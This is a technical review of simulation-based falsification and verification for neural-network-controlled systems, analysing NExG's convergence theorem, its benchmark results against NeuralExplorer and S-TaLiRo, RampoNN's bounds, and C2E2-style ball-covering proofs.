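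Applying the inequality $k$ times leaves $(1-sp\gamma)^k d_0$ plus a geometric series of absolute errors. The series adds up to at most

$$\frac{p\,\eta_2\,\varepsilon_{abs}}{sp\gamma} = \frac{r_\varepsilon}{s},$$

which completes the proof.

To find how many corrections suffice for a tolerance $\delta$, set the bound to be at most $\delta$ and solve for $k$. This is possible only if $\delta > r_\varepsilon/s$. Then

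$$k^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(d_0/(\delta - r_\varepsilon/s)\bigr)}{-\ln(1-sp\gamma)} \right\rceil .$$

This number grows with the relative error, which slows the contraction, and with the absolute error, which uses up part of the tolerance.

### The bound in the running example

Clipping the force in the double-integrator example complicates the expansion bounds, so suppose first that the controller applies $u = -(2x_1+3x_2)$ at every state. The sensitivity is then $\Phi(x_0,v,t) = e^{At}v$ for every initial state $x_0$. The tightest bounds are the smallest and largest singular values of $e^{At}$, which are the least and greatest factors by which it can scale a vector's length.

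| Time $t$ | $\eta_1$ | $\eta_2$ | Ratio $\eta_2/\eta_1$ | Relative error must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.982 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.798 | 12.8 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.0066 | 0.377 | 57 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.000014 | 0.021 | 1,470 | 0.07% |

This example uses $t = T = 1$ and a network with a relative error of 0.02 and an absolute error of 0.0001 for displacements up to $r = 0.05$. Then $\gamma = 1 - 0.02 \times 12.8 = 0.744$ and $r_\varepsilon = 0.0001 \times 0.798/0.744 = 0.000107$. From an initial distance of 0.2 with $p = 2$, the scaling factor $s$ may lie between about 0.0005 and 0.25. At $s = 0.25$, each correction multiplies the distance by at most 0.628, and the error floor is 0.00043. After nine corrections, the distance is at most $0.628^9 \times 0.2 + 0.00043 \approx 0.0035$, which is within a tolerance of 0.004. An exact inverse sensitivity would have needed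 six corrections.

Smaller steps weaken the guarantee, because every network call can add the same absolute error, however little progress it is meant to make. With $s = 0.05$ the floor rises to 0.0021 and the guaranteed count to 61 corrections. With $s = 0.02$ the floor is 0.0054, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the search reaches the tolerance. Larger values of $p$ don't raise the floor, because $p$ cancels out of it. Raising $p$ to 4, the most that $s = 0.25$ allows, cuts the guaranteed count from nine corrections to three. The guarantee is therefore best when the search simulates as rarely as the theorem's conditions permit, provided that the network's error limits hold at the predicted states along the way.

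The floor also depends on where the search begins, because $s$ cannot exceed $r/d_0$. Once the search is close to the target, the designer can restart it from the current trajectory, which makes $d_0$ much smaller and allows a larger $s$. With $p = 1$ and $s = 1$, the floor in the example drops to 0.000107. The theorem's conditions allow $s = 1$, although the algorithm's description keeps $s$ below 1.

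Restoring the clipping makes the requirements stricter. If two masses are released far from the origin, a constant force of $-1$ acts on both for the whole first second, and the matrix that governs their separation stretches some displacements by a factor of 1.618. Near the origin, other displacements still shrink to 0.062 of their length. The theorem requires one pair of bounds for the whole plane, so the ratio between them at $t=1$ is at least 26. The relative error must therefore stay below 3.9 per cent instead of 7.8, even if the search never goes far from the origin.

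### Long horizons and chaotic systems

The limits in the table tighten quickly even though all trajectories of this stable loop settle at the origin. One component of a displacement decays like $e^{-t}$ and another like $e^{-2t}$, so the ratio between the slowest and the fastest shrinkage grows towards $10e^t$. If every displacement shrank at the same rate, as for $\dot x = -x$, the ratio would stay at 1 and the theorem would accept any relative error below 100 per cent. The condition therefore depends on how unevenly the loop contracts or expands in different directions, and a strongly damped controller can be as unfavourable as an unstable one.

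A longer horizon also makes the inverse sensitivity harder to learn. Goyal and colleagues prove that it is a Lipschitz function, with a constant of at most $1/\eta_1$ for the displacement and $2/\eta_1$ for the state. In the example, $1/\eta_1$ rises from 16 at $t=1$ to 152 at $t=2$, so a small difference in the network's input can require a much larger difference in its output. Goyal and colleagues cite a known result that networks of bounded depth can approximate Lipschitz functions. This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a few dozen trajectories will find it.

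Goyal and colleagues warn that convergence "can fail badly" in chaotic systems. In the Lorenz system with its standard parameters, for example, small displacements near the equilibrium at the origin grow like $e^{11.8t}$ in one direction and shrink like $e^{-22.8t}$ in another. Any pair of bounds that holds on a region containing the origin must therefore have a ratio of at least $e^{34.7t}$. At $t = 0.1$ this is 32, which allows a relative error of about 3 per cent. At $t = 1$ it exceeds $10^{15}$, and the permitted relative error is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

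The absolute error differs more clearly between chaotic and stable loops. The floor is proportional to $\eta_2$, which in the stable example falls from 0.8 at $t=1$ to 0.02 at $t=5$. An error in the initial state therefore has little effect late in that trajectory. Near the Lorenz system's origin, an initial error of one millionth can grow to about 0.14 by $t=1$.

These are worst cases over all states, so a search may still do well where the theorem promises nothing.

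### Why NeuralExplorer stalls

Goyal and colleagues found that some of NeuralExplorer's searches do not converge, which the network's absolute error may explain. The true inverse sensitivity is zero when the displacement is zero, because an end state that is already right requires no change to the initial state. A network trained on both large and small displacements does not have this property built in, so it may return a small change even when none is needed. This error is negligible far from the target, where the search needs a much larger change. As the end state gets closer to the target, the needed change shrinks until it is only as large as the error, and further iterations no longer help.

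To test this explanation, Goyal and colleagues ran new trajectories on four benchmark systems and estimated the absolute error of NeuralExplorer's network for smaller and smaller displacements. The error levelled off above zero. They assumed a relative error of about zero and so counted the whole error as absolute. This inflates the estimate at larger displacements but doesn't affect its limit, because the relative part vanishes as the displacement goes to zero. This is good evidence of an error floor on these four systems, though they claim only that it might explain the stalled searches.

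In the running example, an absolute error of 0.01 in the start state can move the end state at $t=1$ by 0.008, twice the tolerance of 0.004. No number of iterations can guarantee an end state closer than 0.008 to the target. More training data may reduce this distance, but Goyal and colleagues instead trained NExG's network to predict only the direction of the required change and let the algorithm set its length.

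### Is the limit on relative error necessary?

The condition $\varepsilon_{rel} < \eta_1/\eta_2$ is sufficient for convergence, but a search can violate it and still succeed. The theorem measures progress by the distance between the end state and the target. One can also measure progress by the distance between the current start and the correct start, $x^* = \xi^{-1}(z,t)$.

Suppose that the search corrects the whole miss at once, as NeuralExplorer does. The exact inverse sensitivity for the whole miss is $x^* - x_0$, so the network's answer leads to a new start $x_0'$ with

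$$\|x_0' - x^*\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_{rel}\,\|x_0 - x^*\| + \varepsilon_{abs}.$$

After $k$ corrections, the start is within $\varepsilon_{rel}^k\|x_0-x^*\| + \varepsilon_{abs}/(1-\varepsilon_{rel})$ of the correct start $x^*$, and the end state is within $\eta_2$ times that distance of the target. The guarantee holds for any relative error below 100 per cent and does not depend on $\eta_1$, but it requires the network's error limit to hold for displacements as long as the full distance by which the trajectory misses the target.

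In the earlier example of a 20 per cent error, one correction could leave the end state farther from the target than its original 0.01, even though it brought the start five times closer to the correct one. A second correction with the same relative error would leave the start within 0.004 of the correct one and the end state within about 0.003 of the target. The theorem's limit of 7.8 per cent guarantees that every correction brings the end state closer to the target, which is therefore more than the designer needs.

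This argument also works for a restricted initial set, which the theorem does not allow. If $\Theta$ is convex and contains $x^*$, moving an outside start to the nearest point of $\Theta$ never takes it further from $x^*$. For example, all trajectories from the earlier square of initial states around $(0.2, 0)$ end within 0.23 of one another at $t=1$. If the network has a relative error of at most 0.2 and an absolute error of at most 0.0001 for displacements up to 0.23, three full corrections bring the end state within 0.004 of any target that the square can reach. If the end state is still more than 0.004 from a target after three corrections, no start in the square reaches that target at $t=1$. This conclusion holds only if the network stays within these error limits at every state involved, which a test set cannot establish.

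NExG's small steps can still help even when full corrections are possible. The absolute error never decreases as the radius $r$ grows, so a network trained for small displacements may have a much lower floor than one trained for large ones. For a linear loop, the argument about the start also works with partial corrections. But in a nonlinear loop the start follows a curved path towards $x^*$, and its straight-line distance from $x^*$ need not shrink at every step.

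### Comparison with backward integration

The theorem lets the search start anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^n$. A positive $\eta_1$ on the whole of $\mathbb{R}^n$ implies that each state has exactly one start that leads to it at time $t$, so every target is reachable. A designer usually wants to know whether some start in a bounded set $\Theta$ leads to the unsafe set, and the theorem neither proves this nor rules it out.

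The condition also excludes some well-behaved systems. Every trajectory of $\dot x = -x^3$ tends to zero, and by $t=1$ all of them are within 0.71 of zero, wherever they started. A target at $x = 1$ is unreachable at that time, and no positive $\eta_1$ exists. Digital controllers can cause the same failure, because they usually hold their output constant between samples. For example, a controller for the plant $\dot x = u$ might sample the state every $h$ seconds and hold $u = -x/h$ until the next sample. Every trajectory then reaches zero after $h$ seconds, so the end state does not determine the initial state, and the inverse sensitivity does not exist.

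When the conditions hold and the equations are known, the designer can find the start more directly by integrating the reversed equation $\dot x = -F(x)$ from the target for time $t$. In the example, integrating backward for one second from $(0.18, -0.14)$ gives the start $(0.302, -0.007)$ in a single run. This requires no training or expansion bounds. The controller poses no difficulty, because the reversed equation still evaluates the network from state to output.

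Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* examines when such a reversal is valid. For continuous systems, the usual conditions that guarantee exactly one trajectory from each starting state also hold for the reversed equation. Hybrid systems are harder, because the switching rules and any jumps in the state must also be reversible. For a system without free inputs, searching forward from the initial set or backward from the unsafe set settles the same safety question. But the backward computation is more likely to have numerical problems, especially in strongly contracting systems, where forward simulation works best.

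Backward integration can magnify a numerical error by as much as $1/\eta_1$. In the running example this is a factor of 16 for one second and about 69,000 for five. This matters less if the aim is only to hit the target, because the forward run shrinks the errors that the backward run magnified. An inaccurate start can therefore still lead to an accurate end state, and a final forward simulation can confirm it. The magnification matters more when the designer needs to know whether the start lies inside $\Theta$. Learning the inverse sensitivity does not avoid the problem, since the function that NExG's network has to learn can have the same slope of $1/\eta_1$.

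Backward methods also exist for whole sets of states. *BURNS* (2025) lists some that over-approximate or under-approximate the set of states from which a known system with a neural controller reaches a target.

 An under-approximation contains only states that do reach the target, so it proves a reach claim for all of its members at once.

NExG is most useful when the designer has a simulator that only runs forward. Such simulators are common in industry. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for exchanging simulation models between suppliers and manufacturers, lets a supplier deliver a model as compiled code (FMI, 2014). An engineer can still integrate backward if that code returns the rate of change at a given state, by reversing its sign, but has to search for the right initial state with forward runs if the code only advances the state in time.

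Even then, a simple alternative to a trained network is to move the start slightly along each of the $n$ coordinates, simulate again after each move, estimate the sensitivity matrix from the differences and solve for the correction. This takes $n+1$ simulations per correction but no training. The network is the better choice when the designer plans many searches on the same loop.

For a forward-only simulator, the theorem would provide a stopping rule. If the search has not reached the tolerance after $k^*$ corrections, at least one premise is false. But the designer needs $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ to compute $k^*$. If the equations are known, a Lipschitz constant gives exponential bounds, but for the unclipped example these give a ratio of about 1,600 at $t=1$ instead of 12.8.

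Simulated pairs of trajectories cannot supply the bounds either. Each pair gives one factor by which a distance changed, and that factor lies between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, so the range seen in a sample cannot be wider than the true range. If all the sampled runs of the clipped example stay near the origin, the estimated ratio at $t=1$ will be at most 12.8, although the true ratio is at least 26. A network with a relative error of 5 per cent would then appear to satisfy the theorem's condition when it does not.

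## NExG in practice: the experiments and the assumptions left unchecked

Goyal and colleagues tested NExG on 20 closed-loop systems with neural-network controllers but give no expansion bounds for any of them, so the experiments cannot confirm that the theorem applied. The experiments do show how many simulations the search needs, and their settings show which of the theorem's conditions the runs violated.

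The systems have two to six state variables and include several pendulums, a unicycle and four adaptive cruise controllers, which keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The smallest controller has a single hidden layer of ten neurons, and the deepest has ten layers of 20. Trajectories last 200 to 350 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 2 to 3.5 seconds. Most of the systems come from ARCH, a shared benchmark collection for verification research. *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, by Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, describes benchmark controllers from this collection as networks with ReLU hidden layers and a linear output layer. Such networks are Lipschitz, as the theory requires the controller to be.

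### Training on small displacements

For each system, Goyal and colleagues simulated 40 anchor trajectories from random initial states, and ten more from states very close to each anchor's start. These 440 simulations give 400 pairs of neighbouring trajectories, whereas NeuralExplorer would form 780 pairs from the 40 anchors alone. NExG's smaller set of pairs cut training time by up to 60 per cent, to between 8 and 14 minutes, but required eleven times as many simulations.

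The sensitivity approximator has three layers of 512 neurons. It takes the reached state, the direction of the desired displacement and the time as inputs, and outputs the direction in which the start should move. On test data, the mean relative error ranged from 4.2 to 17 per cent. For a unit vector, an error of 17 per cent corresponds to an angle of about ten degrees.

### Comparison with NeuralExplorer

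Goyal and colleagues ran each method 250 times on every system, with random anchors, times and reachable targets. A search stopped when it came within 0.004 of its target or had used 30 simulations. NExG used a scaling factor of $s = 0.5$ and a correction period of $p = 2$. The table gives the mean number of simulations and the mean percentage of the initial distance that remained at the end.

| System | State variables | Mean error of NExG's network | NeuralExplorer: simulations | NeuralExplorer: distance left | NExG: simulations | NExG: distance left |
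|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ARCH-1) | 2 | 16% | 21 | 14% | 5 | 1.8% |
| 2 (ARCH-2) | 2 | 15% | 27 | 9.6% | 6 | 1.3% |
| 3 (ARCH-3) | 2 | 10.2% | 10 | 6.4% | 5 | 2.7% |
| 4 (single pendulum) | 2 | 15% | 18 | 5.5% | 5 | 1.4% |
| 5 (ARCH-4) | 3 | 6% | 30 | 13.3% | 7 | 2.7% |
| 6 (ARCH-5) | 3 | 13% | 24 | 11.2% | 5 | 3.9% |
| 7 (ARCH-6) | 3 | 5.6% | 28 | 12.5% | 5 | 2.1% |
| 8 (ARCH-7) | 3 | 9.5% | 23 | 5.5% | 7 | 1.7% |
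| 9 (ARCH-8) | 4 | 8% | 30 | 12.3% | 12 | 3.5% |
| 10 (ARCH-9-I) | 4 | 4.2% | 29 | 4.3% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 11 (ARCH-9-II) | 4 | 7.3% | 30 | 6.1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 12 (ARCH-9-III) | 4 | 4.5% | 30 | 13.8% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 13 (unicycle) | 4 | 5.3% | 30 | 11.4% | 13 | 2.3% |
| 14 (double pendulum I) | 4 | 8.1% | 29 | 7.6% | 10 | 1.9% |
| 15 (double pendulum II) | 4 | 17% | 26 | 12.7% | 8 | 3.7% |
| 16 (inverted pendulum) | 4 | 9% | 29 | 22.5% | 6 | 2.2% |
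| 17 (cruise control, 3 layers) | 6 | 8.3% | 30 | 8.0% | 8 | 0.4% |
| 18 (cruise control, 5 layers) | 6 | 6.7% | 30 | 6.7% | 7 | 0.4% |
| 19 (cruise control, 7 layers) | 6 | 6.7% | 30 | 5.5% | 6 | 0.3% |
| 20 (cruise control, 10 layers) | 6 | 12% | 30 | 5.4% | 17 | 1.6% |

NExG came closer to the target with fewer simulations on all 20 systems. On nine of them, NeuralExplorer averaged the full 30 simulations, so almost none of its searches there can have reached the tolerance. NExG's success rates are not published, but its mean simulation counts put a lower bound on them. On system 12, for example, NExG averaged four simulations, so at most about 15 per cent of its searches can have used all 30.

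As with NeuralExplorer, the network's mean error poorly predicts how well the search performs. Searches for the unicycle took 13 simulations with a network error of 5.3 per cent, while those for system 1 took five with an error of 16 per cent. One likely reason is that the error measures only the direction of each step, while the search also depends on the step's length.

### The effect of the scaling factor and the correction period

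Goyal and colleagues isolated the effects of the settings $s$ and $p$ by varying them while keeping one anchor, target and time fixed for each system. On system 1, the initial distance was 0.43. The table compares NExG's counts with those for an exact inverse sensitivity.

| $s$ | $p$ | Corrections with exact inverse sensitivity | Corrections NExG needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 466 | 528 |
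| 0.01 | 5 | 92 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The count depends almost entirely on the product $sp$, as the theorem's bound suggests. The same pattern appeared on systems 7, 11 and 17.

The network does not predict the length of each change of start. The published pseudocode sets this length to $s^2\|w\|$, where $w$ is the current miss, because it applies the scaling factor $s$ twice. Under that rule, system 1 would need about ten times as many corrections with $s = 0.01$ and $p = 10$ as with $s = 0.1$ and $p = 1$, but it needed 52 in both cases. The experiments must therefore have used a length proportional to $s$, presumably $s\|w\|$, and anyone who implements the pseudocode should drop one of the two factors.

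### A direction without a length

Setting the length of the change to $s\|w\|$ amounts to assuming that moving the initial state shifts the end state by the same distance. This was nearly true in the four cases with varied settings. If the predicted directions were accurate, the counts for $s = 0.01$ and $p = 1$ imply that the loops changed the length of the relevant displacements by average factors between 0.88 and 1.18.

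Many other loops stretch or shrink displacements much more. An example is $\dot x = x$, with trajectories $\xi(x_0,t) = x_0e^t$. The direction of the correction is easy to predict, because a higher end state requires a higher start. But any change in the start grows by a factor of $e^t$, so each round of corrections multiplies the miss by $|1 - sp\,e^t|$. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, as in the comparison with NeuralExplorer, this factor is 1.72 at $t = 1$. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.272. If the target is 0.372, the first round moves the start to 0.2, and the trajectory then ends at 0.544. The miss has grown from 0.1 to 0.172 and changed sign, and after the next round it is 0.295.

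With these settings the search diverges whenever $t$ exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, although every predicted direction is correct. The true change in the starting point is shorter than the one the algorithm makes by a factor of $e^t$, so the relative error is $e^t - 1$. This error exceeds the permitted 100 per cent when $t$ exceeds $\ln 2$, so the divergence does not contradict the theorem. A smaller $sp$ restores convergence as long as $sp\,e^t$ stays below 2.

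In a contracting loop, the search becomes slower as $t$ grows. For $\dot x = -x$ and $sp = 1$, reducing the distance from 0.2 to 0.004 takes nine corrections at $t=1$, 27 at $t=2$ and 77 at $t=3$.

The theorem is far from covering this algorithm in the double-integrator example, again without clipping. Moving the end state 0.01 to the right at $t=1$ requires moving the start by about 0.095. With a perfect directional network, the algorithm would move the start in the right direction but by only 0.01. This is a relative error of 90 per cent, and the theorem allows 7.8 per cent. The search would still converge, because each correction moves the end state straight towards the target, but it would need 36 corrections to reduce a horizontal gap from 0.2 to 0.004.

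The directional design removes the error floor that probably stalls NeuralExplorer. The length of each change is proportional to the miss, so both the change and its error go to zero as the search approaches the target. In the theorem's terms, the absolute error disappears, but the relative error may become large.

Goyal and colleagues support the design with a plot in which NExG's absolute error keeps falling as displacements shrink. The plotted predictions multiply each predicted direction by the true length of the change, which is known in a test but not during a search. Their error must shrink to zero as the true length does, however inaccurate the direction is. The plot therefore gives little information about the steps the algorithm takes.

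A simple remedy is to divide the next change by the ratio of how far the end state moved to how far it was meant to move. For $\dot x = x$, the first correction moves the end state 2.72 times as far as intended, so dividing the next change by 2.72 puts the trajectory exactly on the target.

### Which of the theorem's other conditions held?

The theorem requires the network's error to stay within a bound at every state, time and small displacement. The published errors are averages, and Goyal and colleagues trained the network to minimise mean absolute error, which puts no special weight on the worst cases. A network with a mean relative error of 4.2 per cent could still have an error of 100 per cent on one input in 25. Even if no error exceeded the mean, the network with a mean relative error of 17 per cent would meet the condition only while the ratio $\eta_2/\eta_1$ stayed below 5.9. For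 the double integrator, the ratio passes that value before $t = 1$.

The error limit must also hold for displacements as long as the search's steps. Goyal and colleagues drew neighbouring starts at a distance of 0.01 from each anchor, although Goyal's dissertation gives 0.001 for what appear to be the same experiments. With $s = 0.5$, a search that begins 0.43 from its target takes first steps of 0.215. If the loop roughly preserves distances, as system 1 did, these steps are more than 20 times as long as the displacements in the training data, or more than 200 times if the dissertation is right.

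NExG's network cannot account for this difference because it receives the direction of a displacement but not its size. Its output is the same for a step of 0.001 and a step of 0.2. This causes no error in a linear loop, where the correct direction is the same for both steps, but in a nonlinear loop the correct direction can change as the step gets longer.

A search could stay within the training radius without many more simulations. For a radius of 0.01 and an initial distance of 0.43, the theorem's upper limits allow $s = 0.02$ and $p = 50$. This gives $sp = 1$, as in the comparison runs, and the additional network calls take little compute. But the largest correction period $p$ in the published runs is 10.

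The theorem also requires an unrestricted initial set, whereas the experiments use a bounded one and move the initial state back to the nearest permitted state whenever it would leave. On system 10, Goyal and colleagues show searches moving along the boundary in this way and still making progress. This is encouraging, but the convergence bound does not apply to these searches.

### What certifying the network would take

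To satisfy the theorem's premise, someone would have to prove an error bound over the network's whole input range. For a system with $n$ state variables, the inputs are the state, the displacement and the time, which have $2n+1$ dimensions in total. A grid with ten points per axis has $10^5$ points for a two-variable system and $10^{13}$ for the six-variable cruise controllers. At a millisecond per point, checking the larger grid would take more than 300 years.

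Even this grid would leave gaps, and closing them requires a limit on how fast the error can change between neighbouring points. Such a limit could combine Goyal and colleagues' Lipschitz bound for the inverse sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant for the network, but it would probably be loose. In the double-integrator example at $t=1$, suppose the grid divides a square of end states with sides of 0.2 into ten cells per side. The farthest point in a cell is 0.014 from its centre, and the bound allows the inverse sensitivity to change by as much as 0.45 over that distance, while the initial set is only 0.2 wide. The general bound cannot account for the fact that the inverse sensitivity of this linear loop does not depend on the state.

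Neural-network verifiers are another option because they bound a network's outputs over a whole box of inputs instead of at single points, but their bounds can also be loose. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) bounded the outputs of networks that predict the behaviour of a water tank and a car engine. For ReLU networks with three layers of 512 neurons, the set returned by a standard verifier was about 21 times as large as the sampled range for the tank and 12 times as large for the engine. NExG's network has the same depth and width, although its first layer is of a different type. Smaller input boxes would give tighter bounds, but the number of boxes again grows exponentially with the dimension. The verifier would also need a proven enclosure of the true inverse sensitivity to compare with the network's output.

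A certified network would matter mainly when the search fails, because a simulation already confirms a successful one.

### The coverage test

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much of the reachable set the search can visit. On system 1, they used a variant of the algorithm to push the end state as far as possible in each coordinate direction and drew a rectangle through the extremes. They picked 200 random points in the rectangle and searched for a trajectory from the initial set to each one. The search came within 0.004 of 137 points.

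The remaining 63 points could be unreachable, or the search could have failed to reach them. For most of them, the best start the search found lay on the boundary of the initial set. This suggests that the right start would lie outside that set and that the corners of the rectangle therefore contain unreachable states. A polygon that fitted the reachable set more closely gave much better coverage, which supports the same explanation. But the search helped to define both shapes, so both could omit a region that it consistently fails to enter.

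In a cleaner test, Goyal divides the initial set into parts, samples initial states from each, simulates them and uses the resulting end states as targets. Every target is then reachable from the initial set, so any failure is due to the search. The dissertation includes a plot of the initial states that the search recovered, but gives no success rate.

### Falsification runs against S-TaLiRo

Goyal and colleagues then tested NExG on falsification, which here meant finding a trajectory that enters an unsafe box during a given time interval. The algorithm picks a state in the box and the time at which the anchor trajectory passes closest to it, then runs the usual search. It stops as soon as any trajectory enters the box. They compared NExG with S-TaLiRo running its default random search. They allowed S-TaLiRo up to 100 simulations on the first 16 systems and 150 on the cruise controllers,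 and allowed NExG up to 50.

The main measure is robustness, the margin by which a trajectory stays outside the unsafe box (positive) or enters it (negative). The figures below cover a selection of the 20 systems, and each is a mean over 250 runs.

| System | S-TaLiRo: simulations | S-TaLiRo: robustness | NExG: simulations | NExG: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.01 | 3 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.02 | 4 | −0.014 |
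| 8 | 36 | 0.008 | 9 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 98 | 0.058 | 6 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 150 | 0.10 | 15 | −0.001 |
| 18 | 150 | 0.81 | 14 | −0.002 |
| 20 | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

NExG needed fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo on every system. Its mean robustness was negative on 17 of the 20 systems, against nine for S-TaLiRo, and stayed positive on systems 8, 9 and 20. S-TaLiRo found slightly deeper violations on systems 2 and 3, but it did worse as the number of state variables grew. Most of the unsafe boxes have sides of only 0.05, so in four or six dimensions a random search rarely hits one, while NExG targets a point inside the box.

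Mean robustness is a poor measure of success, because a few runs that end far from a violation can outweigh many that find a narrow one. On system 8, NExG's mean robustness was positive even though at least four in five runs found a violation. This follows from its mean of nine simulations per run, since a run could stop before the limit of 50 only by finding a violation. The share of runs that found a violation would have been more informative.

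The simulation counts also leave out the 440 simulations that NExG needs for training, whereas S-TaLiRo needs none. On system 1, NExG saves nine simulations per search, so it takes about 49 searches to make up for the training. On system 17, it saves 135 per search and needs only about four searches, and S-TaLiRo's 150 simulations there found no violation. Goyal and colleagues do not test another possible baseline, which is to estimate the sensitivity matrix from a few perturbed simulations. With six state variables, this method needs seven simulations per correction, or about 20 for three corrections. If three were enough, NExG would need almost 40 searches to make up for its training on system 17, where its searches for a given target took eight simulations on average.

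The NExG paper addresses the objection that S-TaLiRo starts from nothing while NExG uses precomputed results. It replies that the designer can reuse the network for many tasks, such as searches that stop early to produce a near miss or move the end state along one coordinate at a time. This holds as long as the controller stays the same. The paper also says the aim is to show the value of learning sensitivity in advance, not to compete with S-TaLiRo. In one demonstration, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations. Starting from S-TaLiRo's best run, NExG found one on its fourth trajectory.

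NExG's search requires only simulated trajectories, which is why Goyal and colleagues argue that NExG suits black-box systems. Its theorem, however, also requires expansion bounds that simulated trajectories cannot supply. NExG handles fewer specifications than S-TaLiRo, and Goyal and colleagues leave disturbances and other external inputs to future work.

### What a failed search shows about safety

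The runs on systems 8, 9 and 20 show that a designer who sees only a failed search might judge an unsafe system to be safe. On each system, NExG's mean number of simulations was below the limit, so some runs found a violation, but the mean robustness was positive, so others did not. The runs on each system used the same loop, initial set and unsafe box, and differed only in where the search began and which point of the box it aimed at.

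A failed run leaves up to 50 simulated trajectories that avoided the unsafe set. They are weaker statistical evidence than the same number of random simulations, because each start depended on earlier results. The starts may also lie close together on one path through the initial set.

### Combining falsification with bounds: RampoNN

Tsujio and colleagues designed RampoNN to rule out part of the search space before falsification begins. It analyses conventional control software with branches, not neural-network controllers. If an engine controller takes one of four branches each time it runs, ten runs can follow $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of branches, and a violation may occur on only a few of them.

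RampoNN first computes the range of control signals that each branch can produce. It then feeds these ranges through a neural network that models the plant, and the resulting states through a second network that computes robustness. This gives a lower and an upper bound on robustness for a whole group of sequences. If the lower bound is positive, every trajectory in the group is safe, and RampoNN discards the group. S-TaLiRo then searches the undecided groups for violations.

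The method depends on tight bounds, so Tsujio and colleagues replace ReLU units with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly limit the polynomials' values. For three layers of 512 neurons, this reduced the computed set for the water tank from 21 times the sampled range to about 2.5 times. For the largest engine model, they report in the text that the computed set is only 19 per cent larger than the sampled one, but according to the volumes in their table it is about 20 times as large.

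In tests with a three-hour limit, S-TaLiRo on its own and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks both timed out without finding the violations deep in the tree of branches. RampoNN was the only method to find such violations in the engine model over ten steps. These results can't be used to rank RampoNN against NExG, because NExG was not tested and the two methods address different controllers.

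RampoNN's safe groups cover trajectories that nobody simulated, so they provide evidence that NExG cannot. This evidence depends on a bound on the difference between the plant and its neural model. Tsujio and colleagues assume this bound and report only the model's mean squared error. The falsifier in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics* (2026) also searches a learned model, but it has no comparable step that proves part of the search space safe.

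Tsujio and colleagues describe RampoNN as sound but not complete, since S-TaLiRo may miss violations in the undecided groups. In their case study, they repaired an engine controller twice, each time after RampoNN had found a violation. On the third version, S-TaLiRo searched the few remaining undecided paths and found nothing. They take this as confirmation of the repair, but a failed search does not rule out violations on those paths.

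## C2E2: proving avoidance by covering the initial set

To prove an avoid claim, an engineer can cover the initial set with balls, simulate from the centre of each ball, and bound how far other trajectories starting in that ball can stray from the simulated one. If no simulated trajectory, widened by its bound, touches the unsafe set, the claim holds for every initial state. In 2007 Donzé and Maler published an algorithm of this kind that estimates the bound from the sensitivity matrix. C2E2, a verification tool from the University of Illinois, uses a proven bound instead.

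### Cover, simulate, widen, refine

Donzé and Maler's algorithm takes an initial set, an unsafe set, a time limit and a precision $\delta$. It starts with a single ball that contains the whole initial set and runs as follows.

1. Simulate from the centre of each ball. If a trajectory enters the unsafe set, return "unsafe" together with its start.
2. Widen each trajectory at every time $t$ by its expansion function $E_{x_0,\varepsilon}(t)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball. The result is a tube that contains every trajectory from that ball.
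3. If no tube touches the unsafe set, return "safe".
4. If some tube touches it but all tubes are already narrower than $\delta$, return "uncertain" together with the starts of the tubes that touch.
5. Otherwise, cover the initial set with smaller balls and return to step 1.

The algorithm always stops. Repeated refinement shrinks the balls' radius towards zero, and the expansion function shrinks with it because trajectories depend continuously on their initial states. After finitely many rounds, every tube is narrower than $\delta$, and step 3 or step 4 ends the run. An "uncertain" answer means that some simulated trajectories pass within $\delta$ of the unsafe set. If the reachable states keep a positive distance from the unsafe set, the algorithm returns "safe" for any $\delta$ below that distance.

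The algorithm needs to refine only the balls whose tubes intersect the unsafe set. Donzé and Maler measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so their balls are cubes, and they split each cube into $2^n$ cubes of half the width.

### Exact tubes for affine systems

For an affine system, $\dot x = A(t)x + b(t)$, the sensitivity matrix gives the expansion function exactly. The difference $y$ between two trajectories satisfies $\dot y = A(t)y$, because $b(t)$ cancels. $S$ obeys the same equation and starts from the identity, so $y(t) = S(x_0,t)\,y(0)$. If the initial states are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, the largest possible distance between the trajectories at time $t$ is $\|S(x_0,t)\|\,\varepsilon$. In a nonlinear system, the Taylor expansion of the trajectory has further terms, which cause the error of up to $M\varepsilon^2$ described earlier.

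Donzé and Maler tried the exact version on an affine system with 50 state variables and random coefficients. The unsafe set contained all states whose first coordinate was at most $d$. For $d = 2.6$, the algorithm proved the system safe with one trajectory. For $d = 2.5$, it returned "uncertain" after 25 trajectories with $\delta = 0.1$ and found a violation after 63 with $\delta = 0.01$.

These counts are low for 50 dimensions, but only two of the 50 initial values were uncertain. The other 48 were fixed at 1, so the algorithm had to cover only a square rather than a 50-dimensional cube.

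### An estimate that can err in either direction

For nonlinear systems, Donzé and Maler use $\|S\|\varepsilon$ as an approximation. To limit the error, they let the user set a maximum ball radius, and the algorithm may answer "safe" only after shrinking the balls to that radius or below. Choosing that radius safely would require the unknown constant $M$.

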